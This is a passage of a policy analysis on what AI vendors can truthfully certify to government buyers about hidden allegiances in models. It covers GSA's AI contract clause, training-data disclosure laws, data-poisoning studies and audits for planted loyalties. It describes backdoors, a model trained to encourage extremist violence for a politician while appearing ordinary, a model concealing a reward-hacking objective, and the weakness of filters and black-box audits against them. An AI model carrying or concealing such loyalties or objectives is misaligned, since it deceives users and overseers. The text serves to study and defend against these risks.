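If the chief executive ordered the allegiance, the certification is false under all five wordings, with one arguable exception. The vendor could argue that the rest of the company made reasonable efforts while he was undermining them, but few courts would accept this. This gives the buyer some reassurance, because leadership has the most power to defeat a vendor's internal controls. But small changes in the drafting can remove this protection. For example, if the vendor leaves the chief executive off the list of people whose knowledge counts, and the other two know nothing, the second wording becomes true.

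The inquiry matters most when an insider has corrupted the model. If the vendor replaced the stated inquiry with the telecommunications definition, the third wording would often be true of such a model, because nobody would have to audit the logs.

Only the absolute wording reliably covers an outsider who poisons the data. Knowledge-qualified wording would probably miss the poisoning, because the stated inquiry is unlikely to find a few hundred bad documents among trillions of words. Intent-qualified wording doesn't cover it, because the vendor didn't intend it. An inherited allegiance is nearly as hard to cover, because the people who know about it work for another company and may have strong reasons not to disclose it.

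The wordings also require the officer to know different things. To sign the second honestly, she needs truthful answers from three people. For the third, she needs to know how far an inquiry could have reached and what it would have found, so in practice she would want the vendor to have carried one out. The fourth is demanding because she is vouching for the intentions of everyone who can direct training on the vendor's behalf. For the fifth, she needs the vendor's records and some idea of what other developers do. She can obtain all of this, at least in principle, but for the first she would need to know what is in the model, which current tests may not be able to show.

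### What federal buyers have asked for

No federal text yet contains any of these five sentences. The closest are the government's rules against political bias, which use most of the same qualifiers.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring that language models bought by the government be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04. The document repeats the order's rule that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

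The exception for judgments that a user can readily see would not help a vendor with a hidden allegiance, which is undisclosed by definition. But the rule covers only what "developers" intend, so it misses outsiders, and it is open to the same argument about rogue employees as the fourth wording above. It also covers only partisan or ideological judgments, so it may not apply to a model that quietly steers contracts to its chief executive's other companies, because that allegiance is not obviously ideological.

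Vought also required agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants more can ask about training that took place abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, and changes that a reseller made to someone else's model. These questions could help an investigator looking for an allegiance, but none is directly about whether the model has one. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as weights, so an agency must rely mostly on what the vendor chooses to write.

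In the memorandum, Vought noted that agencies often buy models through resellers, and that what a reseller can supply depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate. He did not resolve this difficulty, but told agencies to consider it when applying the rules. He also told them to state in each contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. The stated purpose is to support ending a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but the same wording could help the government in a False Claims Act case.

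The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, then tried to write a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the principles of truthfulness and neutrality. GSA did not define the phrase. The ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments was in the same list, so a contractor could argue that it had promised only commercial efforts not to bias its own model on purpose. That promise would be odd, since avoiding deliberate bias takes no particular effort. The government would presumably reply that the ban stood alone, because it had its own "must not".

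The March draft also had a provision on "known biases", which came closer to covering implanted allegiances than anything in M-26-04. On request, the contractor had to hand over documentation of biases including "commercial, political, or personal considerations" and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". A model trained to favour its maker's chief executive would seem to have such a bias. But GSA did not say who had to know of a bias for it to be "known", and the contractor had to provide only existing commercial documentation or disclosures, which are unlikely to mention an allegiance that an executive ordered.

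Other parts of the draft were much stricter. A contractor that supplied another company's model was responsible for that company's compliance with the clause, even if the contractor could not have known about a violation. A reseller could therefore breach the contract because of what someone at the developer had intended.

GSA's revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June at 91 FR 36559, with comments due by 3 August. The contractor must not "intentionally introduce or embed" partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable that quotes the draft. The draft's examples of how someone might do so include the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a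 particular purpose) and system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question). All of these can also give a model an allegiance, or something like one.

The June draft also required a contractor to notify the government within 72 hours of any "known non-adherence" to the clause. This usefully supplements a knowledge-qualified certificate, which describes only what people know on the day they sign. But it also gives a contractor a reason not to investigate, because the 72 hours don't start until somebody knows.

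A contractor could show that its suppliers had complied by obtaining attestations from them. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, these would have to come from the model's developer and from the companies that operated the system, integrated it and provided it as a service. This was a sensible attempt to get a signature from someone closer to the training. But the attestation had to come from an individual "with appropriate authority", and someone with authority to sign for a company might not know how it trained its model.

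In the last of five questions to the public about the draft, GSA also asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign ownership or control of models, where changes could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stayed the same. So GSA had considered something very close to an implanted allegiance to a foreign principal, but its question did not cover a domestic one, such as the vendor's own chief executive.

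### Can a contractor vouch for someone else's training?

The most direct objection came in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). The association (ACT) represents small and medium-sized technology companies, some of which build specialised products on open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for others to use. ACT argued that a contractor doing this cannot audit the developer's training decisions and therefore "cannot certify nor prove" that nobody intentionally introduced an ideological bias. It concluded that the draft effectively barred its members from using open-weight models, since they could not afford to train their own from scratch.

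The argument about proof is sound, and it would apply even more strongly to an allegiance that someone has tried to hide. But it assumes the draft is a promise about everyone's intentions. If the contractor promised only that it had not *itself* embedded partisan judgments, it could sign without knowing anything about the upstream developer. The buyer would then have no assurance about the developer, which is the same gap the fourth wording leaves.

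ACT also argued, less convincingly, that nearly every model would violate the draft because every developer chooses its training data intentionally. The draft prohibited intentionally embedding *partisan or ideological judgments*, and someone who picks physics textbooks over gossip sites has made an intentional choice but not a partisan one. ACT was right that the draft did little to help with harder cases, such as a developer that excludes a website because it considers the site's politics extreme.

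*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), from a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, focuses on where models come from. It describes a "hidden lineage", in which developers routinely fine-tune an open model, distil it (train a smaller model on its outputs), and release the result under another name. According to the association, connections to the original model can persist in the weights without appearing in the documentation, and even forensic analysis of the weights may not establish the origin.

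BSA objected to restrictions on foreign components, not to a certificate about allegiances. Its point still applies to inherited allegiances, because a vendor that can't list the models its own was built from can't ask their developers anything. But the objection is much weaker for a company that trained its model from scratch and kept records. BSA acknowledged something like this distinction when it asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers.

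For contractors that rely on other companies' models, BSA proposed an "actual knowledge" standard. A contractor would satisfy its due diligence duty by reasonably relying on its supplier's documents, unless it actually knew the supplier had not complied. Acceptable documents would include security authorisations under FedRAMP (the government's approval programme for cloud services), SOC 2 reports (in which an auditor assesses a company's controls) and even a marketplace's terms of service. BSA argued that contractors would otherwise be strictly liable for violations they had no commercially reasonable way to detect.

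This would be a poor standard for allegiances because those documents mostly concern how a company secures its systems and its customers' data. A supplier could have excellent security and still sell a model that its own leadership had corrupted or that had acquired an allegiance from poisoned data. The contractor would meet the standard by reading the documents but would learn nothing about allegiances.

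BSA made a better suggestion about the form of the attestation. It asked GSA for clear rules on who may sign and for a standard template similar to the one in FAR 52.204-26(c), on which bidders state whether they supply or use the banned telecommunications equipment. A common template would at least stop each supplier from choosing its own qualifiers. But if GSA also copied the definition of reasonable inquiry that goes with the FAR template, suppliers would not have to audit anything.

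Many contractors also have little power to make a developer sign. BSA's members said they often have no contract with the developer that covers a particular government sale. The publisher of an open-weight model may have no contract with anyone. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). Three Republican senators complained, in a letter that BSA quotes, that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors that have no direct contract with a federal agency.

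EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other civil-society organisations also objected, asking GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements altogether because they were ill-defined. Adding a qualifier does not fix a vague standard. If it is unclear what counts as an ideological judgment, nobody can say whether a company embedded one intentionally or made reasonable efforts to avoid it.

### Who should bear the loss

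An agency can agree that the contractor cannot know what is in the model and still reasonably insist on absolute wording, as a warranty. The warranty then determines who pays if the model turns out to have an allegiance. The agency usually has less control over whether it does than anyone else in the supply chain. A developer decides who can access the weights, how to filter data and what records to keep. A company that builds on another's model can at least choose one whose developer answers questions. An absolute warranty gives both companies a reason to be careful, while a warranty limited to actual knowledge rewards them for not checking the model.

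The argument is strongest against large developers, which control the training and can afford to pay, and weaker against ACT's members. A small company that builds on open weights cannot improve the developer's security, and it usually can't recover its losses from the developer because open-source licences commonly disclaim responsibility. It might also go bankrupt before compensating the agency. Contractors would also charge for the risk. ACT predicted that another uncertainty in the draft, the government's undisclosed tests for bias, would raise prices, and there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller increase from this one. An agency might reasonably demand an absolute warranty from developers and accept a narrower one from small integrators, provided it knows that nobody will compensate it for the losses the narrower warranty excludes.

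The agency has a precedent in ordinary software contracts, where vendors often warrant that their software contains no viruses, back doors, time bombs or other malicious code. Some vendors make this promise absolutely, while others limit it to their knowledge or promise only to scan the software with current commercial tools. A buyer might fairly ask why the warranty for an AI model should be less strict than the one for a payroll system.

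One answer is that software vendors can assess the risk much better than AI vendors can. They can read the source code and run a virus scanner, which compares the finished product with a large collection of known threats. These methods miss some threats, but a vendor can estimate how often and price the warranty accordingly. A vendor that warranted a model against allegiances would largely be guessing at the price.

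The usual malicious-code warranty may not cover an allegiance. These clauses typically define malicious code as code designed to damage or disable a system, or to give someone unauthorised access. "Designed to" is an intent qualifier, but it covers anyone's intent, so a virus planted by a stranger counts. That is better for the buyer than "the vendor has not intentionally". However, a vendor could argue that weights are not code, and that a model which slants its advice towards a foreign ministry does not damage or disable a system or give anyone unauthorised access. The clause might cover a model with a narrow backdoor that weakens a system's security on command. For anything broader, the buyer would need a definition written to cover allegiances.

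### The clause GSA adopted

GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, eight weeks after comments closed. It took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking. In its later alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Wiley expected rulemaking to follow, so the wording may change again. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, a report for the news site FedScoop, found some earlier commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

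GSA dropped the statement about intent. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that one obligation replaced the detailed requirements on truthfulness and neutrality. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users seek factual information or analysis. ACT's members no longer have to certify what someone else intended, but the government no longer has its only express promise that the contractor did not deliberately bias the model.

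Other parts of the clause are also qualified. According to MeriTalk, contractors must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on subcontractors, and must report a material violation within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. They must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet a foreign government's requirements. This last duty is the most relevant to implanted allegiances. It would cover an executive who trained a model to serve a foreign ministry at the ministry's request, but probably not a foreign agency that secretly poisoned the training data, since the agency made no request of the developer.

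The clause would be less effective against a domestic principal. If a chief executive made his model favour his own businesses, he could hardly claim to have made reasonable efforts at objectivity, at least where the allegiance distorted the model's answers to factual questions. An allegiance that affected only the code the model wrote might fall outside that obligation. If an insider or outsider had planted the allegiance despite reasonable precautions, the contractor would have kept its promise.

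The clause also largely does not cover inherited allegiances. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the underlying model, but the due diligence it describes concerns whether subcontractors can handle government data properly. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives the new definition of a subcontractor, which includes only firms that process, transmit or handle that data. A developer that publishes its weights and never sees government data does not seem to qualify, so the contractor does not need an attestation from it.

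Even a contractor that discovered an allegiance after the sale might not have to report it as a violation, because the clause contains no promise that the model is free of allegiances. The separate rule on security incidents may fill part of this gap. It gives contractors 72 hours from discovery to report an incident affecting the model that may compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A model that leaked documents to its principal would presumably meet that test, but it is much less clear whether a model that only gave officials slanted advice would.

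## Statements about training data

A vendor may be able to certify that it trained a model on a particular set of files even if it can't say what the model contains. Its records should show which files it used, so the contracts officer who signs the certification doesn't need to understand the model's weights.

Some statements about data are much easier to support than others. The officer can be most confident about which files the vendor used. She usually knows less about where they came from and which other models wrote parts of them. She knows least about whether anybody planted something in them, which matters most when the concern is an implanted allegiance.

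### Which files the vendor used

A vendor can identify its data files with the same kind of hash that identifies a finished model's weights. It computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list, and then hashes the list. The officer can write that last short value into the certificate. An auditor with access to the stored files can repeat the calculation, and if anyone has changed even one character in one file, the result won't match the certificate. The value reveals practically nothing about what the files contain, so a vendor can publish it without giving away trade secrets.

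As with weights, a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the vendor hashed it. A vendor that hashes each file on arrival can catch an insider who edits it a week later, but one that waits until training starts will hash the edited version.

The hash also can't show that the vendor trained on those files, or that it trained on nothing else. "We used these files" is easier to support than "we used only these files", because the list doesn't reveal whether a file was left out. To certify the "only" claim, the officer has to rely on records of the training run. Proving it to an outsider is a separate technical problem.

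Even a large company can struggle to persuade people that its list of training data is complete. In a copyright case, Meta had by September 2026 identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it used to train its AI. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge made this remark at a hearing and did not rule that Meta had left anything out. A government buyer who receives a similar list has no opposing lawyers to question it.

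### Where the files came from

A vendor with good records knows which web page or seller each file came from. The officer can truthfully certify this, but the buyer learns only where the vendor got the text, not who wrote it or why. Even perfect records of the public code repositories DeepSeek trained on would have listed Pliny's planted text as one more file from a popular website.

Bought data is harder to trace because the seller may have collected it from other people. The officer can say that the vendor bought a dataset from a named company and attach that company's statement about the data's sources. She shouldn't repeat the statement as if the vendor had checked it.

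The UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading AI developers and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A developer that can't say whether its data includes people's names and addresses, which nobody had tried to hide, is unlikely to know whether it includes a few hundred documents that somebody wrote to look ordinary.

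### Which filters ran, and which models wrote the synthetic data

A statement about filtering is a process statement. A vendor with decent records can make it precise by giving the version of each filter, the data it ran on and the number of documents it removed. A buyer may read too much into such a statement, since "We filtered the data for poisoned content" is true even if the filter missed all of the poisoned content.

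The vendor could also state how well its filter caught known examples of poisoned data, but that score depends heavily on the examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested automated filters on several kinds of poisoned data. On an ordinary backdoor dataset with an odd word as its trigger, a word-frequency check and an AI reviewer both caught every poisoned example. On the data that made models favor Britain and three other targets, neither caught more than 6%, even when tailored to the attack, and they flagged clean data about as often. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the perfect score on the backdoor dataset while selling a model trained on poisoned data that the same filters mostly miss.

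The officer can name the models that her own company used to generate synthetic text. She can't do the same for text that the company bought or scraped, since much of the text on the web now comes from models and isn't labeled. It is therefore safer to certify that "we generated synthetic data only with the following models" than that "only the following models wrote any of our training data".

Naming a model also doesn't establish who trained it or on what data. The named model may be a renamed derivative of another model, so BSA's complaint about hidden lineage applies here too.

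### What the law requires vendors to publish

Two laws already require public statements about training data. Both are mainly useful to people who want to know whether a developer used their work or personal information, and neither requires much detail.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems publicly available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists several of the topics, including the datasets' sources and owners, approximate size, collection period, and any modifications. Developers don't have to publish the datasets' full contents.

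*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary of the training data might give her a dataset and a range of dates to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A buyer worried about planted documents is in a harder position than the illustrator because the buyer does not know which documents to look for.

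The law also exempts national security and defence applications, so some of the agencies with the most to fear from an implanted allegiance may not get even a summary. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, but California's attorney general can choose to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

xAI, which makes Grok, is challenging AB 2013 on constitutional grounds, arguing among other things that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalities about the industry and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

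xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the judges of the Ninth Circuit appeared sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, so the law remains in force for now.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even for free, must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary, which must cover every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning and name any model on the market that the provider used to generate synthetic data. Anthropic's system card mentions such models but doesn't name them, so it would not be enough by itself.

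The template still requires little detail. A provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. Providers need not give the exact mix of sources. They must identify a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text or images. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that they have such licences and state the type of data. They need not name other private datasets unless these are already publicly known.

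The template requires providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small site with 250 planted pages might not appear. If the attacker used a big site, as Pliny did with GitHub, the list would show only the site's domain. Providers must also describe how they removed illegal content, such as terrorist material, but a planted document can be legal. A provider could therefore complete these sections accurately for a poisoned dataset.

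A provider whose model was on the market before August 2025 may leave out information that it can't find or could recover only with disproportionate effort, but it must state and justify the gap. This provision would be worth copying in a certificate, because a buyer learns more from an admitted gap than from a vague sentence that hides it.

Compliance with the EU rule has been slow. The obligation began to apply in August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider, after what it describes as an exhaustive search.

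The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. A company that breaks the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used any specific work, so even an enforced summary is not an audit of the data.

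Trade secrets partly explain this vagueness. A private certificate could avoid some of the problem, because a vendor can show a buyer's auditor a full list in confidence. But Vought's memorandum discourages federal agencies from demanding sensitive technical data, so a vendor would probably have to volunteer the list.

### How few documents a simple backdoor needs

These summaries leave out small sources, which rarely matter to a copyright holder or a customer comparing products but can matter a great deal to someone looking for poisoned data. The main evidence for this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment behind the 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne used.

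The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and the rest, all smaller models, on half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random and repeated every combination three times.

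The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by scoring how unpredictable the model's output was with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the score by 50 points, the text was noticeably broken. When the training data included 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 points in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

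Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest models in the study were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

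The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, longer than Banerjee and Aarne assumed. With that length, their estimate of how much poison an attacker needs to get past a filter rises by nearly half, but it is still a tiny share of the data.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German and one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

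Getting the documents into the training data may not be difficult. The paper cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used open dataset. That 0.27% is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. If an officer truthfully certifies that some of the training data came from Wikipedia, the buyer may therefore feel safer than he should.

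But a model that produces gibberish in response to a simple trigger has no allegiance to anyone. The researchers did not test whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, or whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiment therefore adds little to the thin evidence that an outsider could give a model a broad allegiance this way.

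### How much an inspector would have to read

Suppose the officer wants to certify that nobody planted anything in the data, and asks her engineers to check. The dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them planted. The engineers read a random sample, and we assume, generously, that they recognise every planted document they see.

If *N* is the number of documents, *k* the number planted and *n* the size of the sample, the chance of finding at least one planted document is 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*nk*/*N*). For a sample of one million, *nk*/*N* is 0.25, so the engineers would have only about a 22% chance of finding one, even if they read the whole sample.

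If a dataset of one billion documents contained 250 planted ones, engineers would need to read about 12 million documents chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. At a minute each, that would take 100 people about a year. If they found one, they could search the rest of the data for the same trigger or source. If the dataset had ten billion documents and the same 250 planted ones, a random sample of one million would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

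A clean sample does support a narrower statement. If the engineers read a million random documents and find no planted ones, the officer could honestly certify, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million are recognisably planted. But that rate still allows up to about 3,000 such documents in the whole dataset, twelve times as many as the simple backdoor needed.

Sampling works much better against heavier poisoning. If planting an allegiance took 250,000 poisoned documents instead of 250, a sample of about 12,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if broad allegiances need far more data, as Kwon suspects, a modest inspection that finds nothing might be good evidence that nobody made a crude attempt to plant one.

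A vendor can scan its whole dataset with software instead of relying on samples, but the software makes mistakes. One of the filters that Draganov and colleagues tried wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean examples. At that rate, it would flag 36 million documents in a dataset of a billion. The vendor could delete them all without losing much of its data, but it could hardly check them all by hand, so it might remove the poison without learning that someone had planted it. It would also have no way of knowing what the filter had missed.

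### Traits in data that looks harmless

The arithmetic assumes that an inspector can recognise a planted document, but some planted documents may contain nothing recognisable. Draganov and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Alex Cloud and others found that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls from data unrelated to owls. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, which made it look less threatening in practice. Also in 2025, Jan Betley and others found that narrow and apparently innocuous training data could change a model's behaviour much more broadly than its content would suggest.

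*Phantom Transfer* found that, in most cases, preferences passed between models from different developers and survived all 11 data defences the researchers tried, including having another model rewrite every answer in the dataset. The samples looked harmless to the researchers, though they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. The study transferred only preferences, which showed up when the researchers asked a model to name its favourite country, leader or religion.

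The result also depended on the *share* of the data that was poisoned, whereas in the experiment by Souly and colleagues the *number* of poisoned documents mattered most. If the dependence on share holds more generally, an outsider who can plant only a few hundred web pages is unlikely to pass on a preference like this. The greater risk comes from a source that supplies a large part of a small dataset, such as an insider working on post-training or another company's model used to generate synthetic examples.

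The statement "We reviewed the training data and found nothing suspicious" could therefore be a half-truth. The officer should add that the review would not have detected traits carried by ordinary-looking text.

### What a complete and true list leaves open

The officer can sign most statements about data if she words them to match the vendor's records. For each statement, the table shows how far her knowledge goes and gives an example of an allegiance the statement would miss even if true.

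| Statement | Can she know it? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The training files match this list of hashes." | Yes, if the vendor kept the files | Poison that was in them when the vendor hashed them |
| "We trained on no other files." | Only as far as the records of the run are reliable | The same |
| "We obtained each file from the source listed." | Yes | Text that an attacker posted on a listed site |
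| "We ran these filters, with these results on known examples." | Yes | Poison unlike the examples |
| "We generated synthetic data only with these models." | Yes, if the vendor logged their use | A trait inherited from one of them |
| "Nobody planted anything in the data." | No | An allegiance that came with another developer's weights |

Suppose a vendor could give the buyer a complete, accurate list of everything the model learned from. If an outsider had poisoned the data, the planted documents would be on the list, correctly labeled as web pages. If the chief executive had ordered staff to train an allegiance into the model, the examples that taught it might be listed as "customer service dialogues, set 14". The buyer would need to open the files to have any chance of noticing either problem, and even then might see nothing odd.

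Some allegiances would not come from the listed data. An insider could alter the weights directly. In post-training, a model learns from scores that people or programs give its answers, so someone could teach it to favour a principal by changing how a program scores them. A list of texts would not show that change. If the vendor started from another developer's weights, its list would cover only the data it added. In that case, the EU template has the provider name the original model and link to that model's summary, if one exists.

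A list of training files can also make a sound model look compromised. An auditor might find a planted document among the files, but the model may have learned nothing from it, or later training may have removed what it learned. The buyer would still have to test the model to find out.

The list would be most valuable once somebody knew what to look for. If researchers discovered a new trigger two years after the sale, an auditor could search the files that the model had trained on and use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them since. This works only if the vendor still has the files, so a buyer who asks for hashes should also ask the vendor to promise to keep the data.

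## Statements that a model has no hidden behaviour

Most buyers care more about what a model does than about what it learned from. "This model has no hidden behaviour" is a claim about outcomes, so it covers an allegiance from any of the four sources, and even a backdoor that benefits nobody. But the contracts officer can't check it against the vendor's records. Somebody has to test the model, and the officer has to decide what she can truthfully say if the tests find nothing.

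### What a clean test result proves

A statement that a model has no hidden behaviour is false if even one input triggers such behaviour, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and real prompts are often longer. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but a trigger can be gibberish too.

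Testers can try a random sample instead. Suppose they draw 100,000 prompts at random from the kind of queries the model will receive in use, and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves on a fraction *p* of such queries, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes 100,000 test prompts without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. A model that answers 100 million queries a day could misbehave up to 3,000 times a day without exceeding that bound. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million test prompts without a failure.

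Even this bound holds only if the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6 in 100,000. Advice that slightly favours one supplier may look reasonable in any single answer, and testers might notice the slant only by comparing hundreds of answers.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers sampled. An attacker will usually choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. The model's failure rate on ordinary prompts may then be zero, even though the attacker can set off the behaviour whenever he likes. The officer could truthfully certify a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 for ordinary office queries, but the buyer would have no protection against that attacker. The figure also would not apply to an intelligence agency whose analysts ask different questions.

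### Looking for a planted objective

Auditors can do better than random sampling by looking for suspicious behaviour and investigating it. To measure how well this works, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In a well-known 2025 test, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal it. Four teams with different kinds of access looked for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that inspected the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

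Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and they all studied the same model. The model's hidden objective also served no principal. Lamerton and Roger's own experiment, published in May 2026, is closer to what a government buyer fears.

The models were three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards political violence or sabotage. Each model did this in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met these conditions. The models did it at most 2.5% of the time when the user wasn't an extremist, and at most 1% when an extremist supported a different politician, so almost every user would have seen an ordinary assistant.

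The auditors had only black-box access. They ran five fixed tests:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the beginning of a confession and had the model continue it, a technique called prefilling.
- They did the same with what looked like the model's private notes.
- They removed the formatting that makes the model answer as an assistant.
- They had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

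Each test consisted of ten prompts, and the auditors collected three answers to each prompt. They detected nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when they repeated the tests knowing the conditions under which the loyalty activated. Once they knew which politician the model served, detection rose to between 0% and 17%, depending on the test and the model. Across the three models, that is about 21 revealing answers out of 450.

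The samples are small. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the answers came from only ten prompts. But an auditor who relied on these tests without knowing the politician's name would have reported all three disloyal models as clean.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model simulates users to test another in long scenarios. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level of information given to Petri. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until it had both the politician's name and the activation conditions. When it had both, hand-checking found the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one.

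The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. It seems to have complied with extreme prompts regardless of whom they favoured. An auditor who had tested only the original model might have wrongly accused its developer of planting a loyalty.

Comparing principals helps with this problem. When the researchers ran their fixed tests on the middle-sized model with full information, the right politician's name produced the loyal behaviour 18% of the time, against 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor could in principle test every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition and look for a pair that stands out. But with 1,000 principals, 100 conditions and 20 audits per pair, this would take two million audits. A buyer could make the search much shorter by naming the thirty states and companies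 it worries about most. The vendor could then certify that it had tested for loyalty to those thirty. However, a test may miss a loyalty even when the auditor has the right name.

Confessions are also unreliable evidence, because a model under pressure to admit to a secret loyalty will sometimes make one up. An AI judge flagged 106 answers in the fixed tests as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers upheld only 71 on review.

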